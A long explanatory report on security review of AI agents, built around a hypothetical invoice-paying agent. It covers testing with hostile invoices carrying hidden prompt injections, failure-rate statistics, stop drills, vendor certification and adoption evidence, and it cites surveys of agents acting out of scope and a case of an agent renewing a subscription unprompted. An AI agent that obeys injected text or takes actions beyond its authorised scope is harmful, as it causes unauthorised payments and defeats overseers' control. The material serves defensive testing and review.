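Reporting only that there were no unauthorised payments would be accurate but omit the nine attempts, which show that the hidden text misled the agent 3% of the time and that the company was relying on the payment system to block the payments. That reliance is acceptable where the payment system has a rule to block them. But the system would still pay an inflated amount that stayed within the value of the goods delivered. The 3% rate is a concern in that case because only the model's behaviour protects the company.

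The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, so the tester should run each invoice several times. They also warn that agents may behave differently during tests. Test invoices should therefore look like real ones, with ordinary supplier names and amounts.

### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose that none of 300 hostile invoices causes an unauthorised payment. Let *p* be the chance that one such invoice succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

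(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. An attacker can send another 200 invoices of the same kind for almost nothing, and at a 1% failure rate, two would succeed on average, with an 87% chance of at least one success.

For most purposes the bound is close to 3/*n*:

| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
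| No successes in 30 attempts | 10% |
| No successes in 300 attempts | 1.0% |
| One success in 300 attempts | 1.6% |
| No successes in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are about a year old, but the lower rate is still useful for judging a test. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure.

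The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a tester writes ten attacks and words each one thirty ways, the thirty versions of each attack may well succeed or fail together. If they always do, the company has effectively run ten tests instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%.

The bound also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy for NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If the 300 invoices came from testers who had never seen the agent's instructions, the test provides little evidence about attacks by a former employee who has. It provides no evidence about attacks that alter a tool instead of an invoice. OpenAI's list of what to test has eight classes of attack and failure, and hostile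 invoices mainly cover prompt injection. The other classes include stolen or excessive authority, poisoned memory, compromised components, runaway execution and tampering with logs.

Even within one class, results go out of date as attackers learn, so Ahmad and colleagues planned to repeat their competition every quarter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of Gray Swan's competition from late 2025 to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. It also mentions a later contest against production harnesses, which are closer than a bare model to what a company deploys.

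Reviewers don't need this arithmetic for a fixed rule. If the payment system always refuses amounts above the value delivered, attacks that depend on such amounts can't succeed while the rule and the delivery records are correct. A reviewer who applies the 1% bound to every attack will overestimate the risk from those the rules cover and underestimate the risk from the rest.

### Tools in combination, and stop drills

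OpenAI recommends testing tools together as well as alone. The invoice agent has six tools: four for looking up orders, deliveries, payments and vendors, one for sending replies and one for requesting payments. A tester can try all 15 pairs in an afternoon. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs, and longer sequences add more combinations, so the tester has to start with the paths on the map that lead from outsiders' text to a serious effect.

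To test for the price leak, the tester puts an unusual price in a competitor's test order, such as £41.37 per bracket, and runs the agent on hostile invoices from the bracket supplier. If "41.37" appears in any outgoing message, the limits have failed, even if each tool call was permitted. The tester should also search the agent's memory and the text sent to the model's provider, because the price should not appear there either.

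Stop drills test people as well as software. The security team halts the agent in the middle of a run, without warning the accounts team, and times each step:

- The payment system should refuse the next request immediately and hold the queue.
- The token service should issue no more tokens. The tester keeps using an old one until the accounting system refuses it, which should take no more than ten minutes.
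- The harness should end the run, and the document reader should stop too.
- Someone should be able to say which payments went out in the last hour, and on whose authority.

At least one drill should take place at night, when the agent is working and the finance manager isn't. OpenAI advises running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also recommends documenting what must happen before the agent resumes work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) likewise recommends verifying containment before restarting. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but restarting an agent with the fault still in place is just as bad in an accounts department.

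### Making the decision

Luong Tuan and Sanyal approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, require a senior person's approval for one that passes 80% to 95%, and reject one that scores lower. This pass rate gives every failure the same weight. If an agent were tested on 300 hostile invoices and made unauthorised payments on 15 of them, it would score exactly 95% and go into production.

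A reviewer can instead sort the results by consequence:

- **Approve** if something outside the model enforces every limit that matters, the tests of those limits pass, and someone with the authority to do so has accepted the remaining losses in writing.
- **Approve with conditions** if the faults are known and the company can restrict the agent until it has fixed them. Each condition needs an owner and a deadline, and a system should enforce the restriction in the meantime.
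- **Reject** if a serious limit fails with no restriction to replace it, or if nobody can say what the agent can reach.

Someone other than the reviewer should accept the risk of the remaining losses. For the invoice agent, that person is probably the finance director, who would have to explain a loss of £80,000 if one occurred. That is the most a two-day fraud could take in payments made without approval.

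### The same agent, reviewed twice

Suppose two versions of the invoice agent come up for security review. One runs under the finance manager's account, which is the quick way to get it working, and the other has a complete specification.

| Reviewer's question | Under the finance manager's account | With a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who made this payment? | The logs show the finance manager, whoever acted | `invoice-agent`, for a named clerk or for the accounts team |
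| What can it read? | Whatever the manager can, including payroll; nobody has listed it | The records of the supplier whose invoice it is handling |
| Where can it send data? | To anyone the manager can email | To the address in the vendor record, the payment queue and the model's provider |
| How much can it pay with no second decision? | £50,000 at a time, any number of times | £2,000 at a time, and £40,000 in any 24 hours |
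| What stops it changing a supplier's bank account? | Nothing | The accounting system gives it no write access |
| Can staff stop it without stopping anyone else? | No, because the manager uses the same account | Yes |
| What would reopen the approval? | Nobody has decided | A written list of changes, and an expiry date |

The reviewer rejects the version that uses the manager's account, without needing to test it with a hostile invoice. The reviewer could list everything the account can reach, since the permissions are recorded, but mapping that access is the team's job, and the answers about payments and bank details would still be grounds for refusal. In the meantime, the team can try the agent on copies of last year's invoices, with no connection to live systems.

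With the complete specification, the reviewer can move on to the tests, which reveal two faults. The payment system still applies the £2,000 threshold to each invoice separately, so a supplier can avoid the finance manager by splitting a large invoice. In the stop drill, the document reader kept running for seven minutes after the harness had stopped.

The reviewer approves the agent with conditions. The agent may start matching invoices and queuing payments immediately, but clerks must release every payment until the payment system applies the threshold to each order's total. The company has 30 days to fix the document reader. This fix can wait because the reader has no network access and cannot request payments.

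The specification gave the reviewer enough information to judge the second agent, and the agent's low limits made approval possible. The reviewer should have rejected a specification that explicitly allowed the agent to release £50,000 payments, even though it would also have included an answer to every question in the table.

### Reviewing an agent that the company buys

If the manufacturer buys its invoice agent as a service, the vendor runs parts that the reviewer cannot inspect. OpenAI describes how the responsibilities move:

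| Responsibility | The company runs the agent | The vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the harness and its servers | Company | Vendor |
| Keeping customers' data apart | Does not usually arise | Vendor |
| Protecting stored credentials | Company | Vendor, if its platform stores them |
| Limiting what those credentials allow | Company | Company |
| Deciding who may use the agent, what data it gets and what needs approval | Company | Company |

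The company therefore keeps the decisions that matter most for payments. It still runs its own payment system, so it can send every forbidden request in the earlier table without the vendor's help. It needs the vendor to answer questions about the harness, such as which model version is running, whether one customer's memory is accessible to another, and how quickly a halted run stops. OpenAI, itself a vendor, suggests asking suppliers for their threat models and past security audits before connecting their services.

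Vendors publish little of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 25, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a developer's safety report) for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Yet only five had no documented compliance standards, so a buyer was far more likely to find a compliance certificate than test results for the agent.

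The index also found no documented way to stop four agents that could run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

For HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, Staufer and colleagues found compliance certifications, including SOC 2, and a mention of a penetration test by an outside firm, but no description of the method or results. They did not test any agents themselves, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. A vendor may show a customer more under a confidentiality agreement than it publishes, so the reviewer should ask.

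The documents that vendors usually offer cover different things:

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire | The vendor's own answers about its AI controls | Whether the answers are true of this product |
| SOC 2 report | An auditor's view of the vendor's general controls over its service | Risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection |
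| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages its AI work | How the agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls specific to agents, with technical tests | The buyer's own configuration, and any agent outside the certificate's scope |

The questionnaire follows the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls now in version 1.1. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for yearly assessments by independent experts, with adversarial testing "where applicable". Such testing clearly applies to an agent that reads strangers' emails. The matching *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* has auditors interview staff and check records of earlier audits, among other things. Those steps would not have found the split invoices, though they are reasonable ways to learn whether a vendor is well run.

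AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to what a reviewer of agents needs. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it involves more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The audit firm Schellman was the first to offer it. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar service in which BSI audits the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls.

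Zeltser's main concern is the number of roles AIUC plays. It writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zeltser compares this to the credit ratings that companies bought for themselves before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. The incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of the loss the policies cover.

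AIUC-1 also lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which one to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the certificate names the agent, tools, model versions and data flows they will actually use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Even if everything matched, the certificate would not show that the manufacturer had set its own £2,000 threshold correctly. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product of the vendor and the customer, neither of whom can fully see the other's part. The customer therefore has to test the two parts working together.

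### What US official guidance offers

US federal agencies have long reviewed systems before letting them operate. A senior official authorises each system, and its *authorization boundary* encloses all the components that the decision covers. Connected systems stay outside the boundary if they have their own authorisation. For the invoice agent, the boundary might include the harness, gateway, document reader and memory store, but not the accounting and payment systems.

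An authorization boundary shows what a decision covers and who answers for it, whereas a trust boundary shows where something needs checking. The document reader and the harness are inside the same authorization boundary, but the harness must still treat the reader's output as untrusted. Agents can also make an authorization boundary harder to maintain, because an agent that can connect to a new tool server by itself can change what is inside the boundary without the authorizing official knowing. A gateway that accepts only approved tools prevents this.

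The official's decision draws on NIST's catalogue of controls, which was not written with agents in mind. NIST is therefore preparing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. (The project dropped "AI" from its name in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.) As of October 2026, NIST had released a concept paper for the whole series and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no overlay for agents, so reviewers should ask any vendor that claims to comply with "the NIST agent overlay" what it means.

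Companies want the overlays. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reviewed the replies to NIST's January 2026 request for information and found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Riggs and colleagues, who summarised the same replies in May for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also asked the government for implementation guidance, standards and help with sharing information. They chose to write in, and many of them sell AI or security products, so their replies are better evidence of what the industry wants than of how secure agents are.

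Until the overlays appear, a company can use the existing catalogue for the ordinary parts of the system, such as accounts, logs and backups, and its own boundary specification for the rest.

### When to review again

The Five Eyes agencies' procurement agent shows why one review at launch is not enough. Nobody rechecked its broad permissions after deployment, and other agents came to rely on its output. An attacker who compromised a minor tool could then approve payments. The audit logs looked legitimate because a trusted agent had carried out the actions, and this delayed detection.

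A stricter review at launch could have narrowed the access, which would have helped most. But it could not have covered the other agents' dependence on the procurement agent, which came later. Rechecking the procurement agent's settings might not have revealed that dependence either, because the change was in the agents that used its output. The reviewer has to look at the gateway's log to see which programs call the agent, and ask what they do with its answers.

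Repeated reviews limit how long excessive access lasts, but no schedule would guarantee a review between the compromise of the tool and the first false payment. The checks on each payment limit what an attacker can do before the next review.

Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or an update that adds actions to an old one | The comparison of permissions, and every combination that includes the tool |
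| A new model version or new standing instructions | The hostile documents |
| A new harness version or execution environment | The fixed-rule tests, the hostile documents and the stop drill |
| Access to more data | The map, and the tests for leaks |
| A higher payment limit or fewer approvals | The tests around the threshold, and the acceptance of losses |
| Another agent starts to use the output | The map of both agents |
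| A change to the payment system's rules | All the forbidden requests |
| A new owner | The acceptance of responsibility |
| A serious incident or near miss | A test that reproduces it, and the stop drill |

The company needs its own definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use "control incident" for a significant action that breaks an operator's policies or controls when neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Renewing the document-signing subscription would count, but a payment prompted by a hidden line in an invoice would not. The company's definition should cover both, because either one should reopen the invoice agent's review.

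The manufacturer can automate the fixed-rule tests and run them every night, which leaves people free for the changes that need judgement. It can then complete its specification:

| Field | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Six months after approval | The token service, which issues no tokens after that date |
| Changes that reopen review | Those in the table above | The gateway, which rejects new tools and callers; the token service, which refuses changed versions of the agent; the owner, who reports the rest |

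The owner's part is the weakest because it depends on somebody remembering. A colleague in finance may raise the payment limit without knowing that an agent relies on it. The nightly tests would catch the change by the next morning, because a request for £2,000.01 would go through.

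## Whether explicit boundaries help organisations adopt agents

The manufacturer has mapped its invoice agent's reach, filled in eleven rows of limits and tested them, all for one agent with one narrow job. This makes the agent safer, but it may or may not get agents into use sooner or into more kinds of work. The argument that it does goes like this:

1. Reviewers delay or refuse an agent when they cannot tell how much harm it could do.
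2. Explicit limits let them estimate the harm.
3. Therefore explicit limits speed up approval, and organisations use agents more widely.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only if security review is a major obstacle to adopting agents and the benefits of the limits outweigh their drawbacks.

### Do reviewers refuse what they cannot bound?

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations, which the research firm EMA ran for Cequence, a security vendor. Respondents' organisations had paused indefinitely or dropped 30% of their agent pilots, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases.

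The two figures can be multiplied only if the 48.5% is a share of stalled pilots, and the result would suggest that about one pilot in seven stalled partly over security. The 48.5% may instead be a share of organisations, since 98 out of 202 respondents comes to the same percentage. A security vendor also benefits if readers think security is the obstacle.

Many other organisations deploy agents without knowing what those agents could do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that appears to come from Illumio, another security vendor. Seventy per cent of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

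A boundary specification would probably slow adoption in an organisation that has no security review for it to shorten. There, it would help only by preventing incidents that might later make the organisation withdraw its agents.

Organisations show signs of growing caution. The news site VentureBeat asks those with autonomous agents whether they let agents make certain production changes based on automated tests alone, or are preparing to within a year. The share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The fall is so large for one month that a change in who answered may explain part of it.

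The premise that explicit limits let reviewers estimate harm is better supported. The finance director can estimate the loss from a two-day fraud at £80,000 because the invoice agent has a payment cap. The harm from a leak of prices or patient records is harder to quantify, but a reviewer can at least count the records the agent can access.

The limits have to be enforced, though. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, said most organisations have policies and that the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced". A reviewer who relied on the written policy at such an organisation would approve agents faster but underestimate the harm they could do.

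### What holds agents back in production

The best evidence on deployed agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then based their main results on the 86 surveyed systems already in production or pilot use. Most of the researchers work at universities, and a few at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies including Google, Amazon and SAP supported the study with gifts.

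The survey asked builders to rank five groups of challenges. Only 29 answered for deployed systems:

| Group of challenges | Share ranking it first | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance, such as reliability and speed | 37.9% | 11 |
| Compliance and user trust | 17% | 5 |
| Transparency and governance | 3% | 1 |

That leaves 12 people for the other two groups, data quality and system integration. On these figures, reliability hinders the adoption of agents more than governance does. However, the survey put resistance to attacks in the system integration group, along with testing and connections to old software, so the ranking doesn't show how much security mattered.

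The sample also leaves out agents that never reached a pilot, including any that a security reviewer refused. Answers from the owners of deployed agents about what holds agents back may therefore miss the obstacles that stopped the others.

In figures from AWS, which sells cloud services, 48% of company leaders named a lack of skills as the top barrier, and only 11% felt very well prepared on governance (AWS News, *Agentic AI bridging the widening gap between ambition and execution*, 2026). Explicit limits would help with governance, but they might make the skills shortage worse, since somebody has to know how to write and enforce them.

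Even where review holds up adoption, the cause may be the review process itself. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) covers AWS's *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days, so a two-week experiment might wait a month for approval. Even perfect limits on an agent would not shorten that wait unless the organisation reviewed well-bounded agents faster.

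The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that limits also help teams cope with poor reliability, their main difficulty. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in sandboxes or simulated environments. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agents followed a structured workflow. In the wider survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

So limits may help agents reach production by making their mistakes tolerable, regardless of what security reviewers think. One weakness in this evidence is that some teams set limits through prompts, which are not explicit boundaries. It is also unclear why deployed agents ran for fewer steps than research prototypes. Limits may have helped them reach production, or perhaps only simple agents got there.

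### Organisations that set limits first

Several organisations say they set limits first and then expanded. The most detailed accounts are in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

Dayos, a software company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step:

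| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year on licences. It does not say how long the change would have taken without the scoring, so the speed may have had little to do with the limits. The scoring also looks too generous for password resets, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back does not undo the exposure of any emails the impostor has already read.

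The Cloud Security Alliance describes a health-care IT team that adopted its Agentic Trust Framework after a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team's agent spent two weeks only reading and reporting, then began proposing fixes for people to approve. The reviewers approved more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The Alliance says the work also got faster but gives no figure.

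This is an anecdote about one unnamed team, with no comparison group, and it comes from an organisation promoting the framework. The approval rate could also reflect tired approvers. The story does at least show that a team shaken by a near miss can keep using automation if it starts with a narrow agent.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies and cases compares review times, approval rates or incidents for agents with explicit limits and agents with inherited access. The EMA survey comes closest because it covered both controls and incidents. Only 34.2% of respondents checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted, while the rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. EMA could compare how often agents exceeded their scope in the two groups, but Mascellino doesn't report that comparison. It could also mislead, since organisations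 that check each action probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

An experiment would give a better answer. A large organisation could randomly assign proposed agents to three groups:

- **Inherited access.** The team submits the usual form, and the agent uses an existing account.
- **The same access, written down.** The account is the same, but the team submits a full specification of what it allows.
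- **Narrow access, written down and enforced.** The agent gets its own account and only the access it needs.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether documentation alone speeds up approval, and comparing the last two would show what narrowing the access adds. Without the middle group, nobody could tell whether reviewers had responded to a clearer document or to a safer agent.

The researchers would measure the working days from the start of drafting to the decision, the staff hours spent, the approval rate, and the share of agents still in use six months later. Counting from submission would leave out the time spent writing a specification.

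Suppose reviewers approve a share *p*₁ of the agents in one group and *p*₂ in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

agents. To detect a rise from 60% to 75%, *n* is about 150, or 450 agents across the three groups. Few companies review that many in a year, so several would have to pool their results.

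Studying the effect on incidents needs a different design, because it would be irresponsible to give new agents broad access to live systems just for an experiment. A company could instead take agents that already run on inherited accounts, move them to narrow accounts in random order, and compare incidents before and after each move. Logging would have to be equally good throughout. If it improved after the move, the company would detect more incidents, and the narrow accounts would look more dangerous.

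### The case against

Writing limits takes time, and organisations seem reluctant to do it. The survey that Zorz reports asked people to name their two main controls for AI. Only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last, even though most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, says this is because defining what a new agent should be allowed to do is hard, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has made it useful. He says organisations plan to tighten access once they understand the agent, "but that day rarely comes".

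Tight limits also make agents less useful. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability to gain control. A read-only agent may diagnose a fault at night and then wait until morning for an engineer to fix it. Similarly, the invoice agent cannot explain a short payment to a supplier in its own words.

A restricted agent can still be worth having. Among builders of deployed agents who had compared theirs with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. These builders are not neutral judges, but they had deployed the agents with the restrictions in place.

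The most serious objection to explicit boundaries is that friction pushes people towards unapproved agents. OpenAI warns of this in its security guide, and executives AWS interviewed described it happening. Some teams stopped asking for approval when it took too long, which the AWS report calls pushing the work "underground". Boston University's chief information officer told AWS that some AI use there was "going rogue".

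Malaysian Business reports a survey by Dataiku, an AI vendor, in which 96% of chief executives said their employees used generative AI tools without approval. That figure covers chatbots as well as agents, so it overstates the use of unapproved agents. It also doesn't show that strict rules caused the unapproved use, because people also use unapproved tools where there are no rules.

If a clerk gets tired of waiting for approval and connects a personal agent to the finance mailbox, that agent has all of the clerk's access, with no cap and no log. The manufacturer may then be worse off than if it had quickly approved an official agent with slightly broader permissions. Strict limits on approved agents help only if the manufacturer also makes it hard to connect unapproved ones and gives employees an acceptable alternative.

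### Lighter review for low-risk agents

An organisation can reduce the friction by writing a standard profile for a common kind of low-risk agent and reviewing it once. Suppose the manufacturer wants 12 more agents, nine of which only search internal documents and summarise them for the person asking. If a full specification takes five days of staff time, 12 would take 60 days.

The company could instead spend five days on one profile for document agents. The profile might require each agent to have its own identity, open only files that both its user and its task permit, change nothing, and send nothing outside the company except to the approved model provider. Checking each of the nine agents against the profile might take half a day. Full specifications for the other three would bring the total to 24.5 days.

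The drug company MSD does something similar for its 75,000 employees, according to IMDA. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, taking into account their actions, permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building a system to enforce policies while agents run, and will not allow the highest levels of autonomy until that system is in place.

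Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses a decision tree. As Markovic describes it, the tree classifies projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Teams can therefore find out what the review will require before they start building, which might save more time than a faster review at the end.

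Classification is the weak point, because a team in a hurry has an incentive to describe its agent as low-risk, and an agent may take on tasks outside its profile after approval. The company can reduce both problems by enforcing each profile's limits at the gateway. If the gateway gives document agents only search tools, a team that wants its agent to send emails has to return for a fuller review.

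Enforcement doesn't always require new products. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, reports that more than 300 security professionals most often secured AI with general tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. Existing tools may miss some attacks on agents, but a company can enforce much of a document agent's profile with its ordinary file permissions and mail rules.

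Organisations can also reduce friction by changing how they enforce a limit, without loosening the limit itself. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first released coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems, with no connections to MCP tool servers. Meanwhile, it built a controlled way to reach approved servers. Developers needed complicated local software to use it, so GovTech redesigned it around sandboxes built into the coding tools. It also let developers run some commands in a sandbox without constant approval requests.

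OpenAI adds that when a system blocks a task, the people running it should know which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. An employee who sees only "access denied" has little reason to keep using the official agent.

### Two official views of wider use

Governments and vendors disagree about how widely organisations should use agents once limits are in place. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be less risky.

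OpenAI recommends giving a new agent a clearly defined purpose and only the access it needs for that purpose, then considering more capabilities as evidence builds that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it gains from wider use.

Singapore wants businesses to adopt AI but has no such commercial interest, and its position is closer to OpenAI's. Its digital minister launched a governance framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then release the agent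 gradually.

The disagreement depends partly on what "low-risk" means. Paying suppliers is high-risk if a company judges it before adding any controls. With a £2,000 threshold, a daily cap and checks against purchase orders, the company might reasonably call the remaining risk low. IMDA explicitly asks about this remaining risk. If the Five Eyes agencies also mean the remaining risk, the two positions are close on payments, and explicit limits would make the agent acceptable.

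The Five Eyes advice and Singapore's framework differ more on sensitive data. A cap on payments doesn't make suppliers' bank details less sensitive, so a strict reader of the Five Eyes advice would not give the invoice agent access to them. Under Singapore's framework, the company could let the agent read the details if it limited where the agent could send them.

The two sets of advice are also closer for immature products. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw, the agent from the gym-booking story, as supplied in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The Five Eyes agencies cite immature standards and gaps in security tools as reasons for concern, so they may relax their advice as these improve. Until then, a company that runs critical infrastructure has good reason to follow the stricter advice, because an agent's mistake there could harm people who never agreed to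 the risk.

### Banking, health care and government

How much explicit limits help adoption also depends on what the law already requires. Their effect differs under three existing rules, none of which was written for agents.

Under the UK's senior managers regime, banks assign defined responsibilities to named senior managers. Regulators can act against a manager personally if the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Nandakumara told Zorz that UK regulators, under this regime, and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI.

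This makes the owner row of an agent's specification essential, and the owner needs limits they could defend to a regulator. An executive who may have to answer personally for an agent is unlikely to approve one with unknown reach, so the argument that explicit boundaries help adoption is probably strongest here. Organisations may still use agents quite cautiously. Bank of Singapore, which operates under different rules, uses agents to draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth. Each agent does one narrow task when a set workflow triggers it, and people make the decisions.

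The US health privacy rules known as HIPAA include a "minimum necessary" standard. For most purposes other than treatment, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to use and share only the patient information the purpose requires. It must also identify which staff need access to which kinds of information.

One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for care. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. Under the HIPAA standard, the data row for this agent should list the records each step needs. Looking up coverage requires a policy number, for example, but not notes from therapy sessions. If the agent used a clinician's login, it could open every record that clinician can, and the hospital would struggle to justify this as the minimum the task requires. A hospital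 that complies with HIPAA has already done some of the work of writing a specification, so setting explicit limits should take it less work than it would take a manufacturer.

In the US federal government, only officials with delegated authority can commit the government to a contract, and only within the limits of that authority. An agent can compare offers and prepare an order, but such an official has to authorise the commitment. The agent's specification therefore needs to list signing contracts as a forbidden action, and the purchasing system has to reject any order without the official's approval.

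The manufacturer made a business decision to forbid the invoice agent to renew the document-signing subscription, and could reverse it if the agent earned enough trust. A federal agency cannot choose to let an agent sign its orders. A long record of good recommendations might justify letting its agent prepare more orders, but would not give the agent the authority to sign them.
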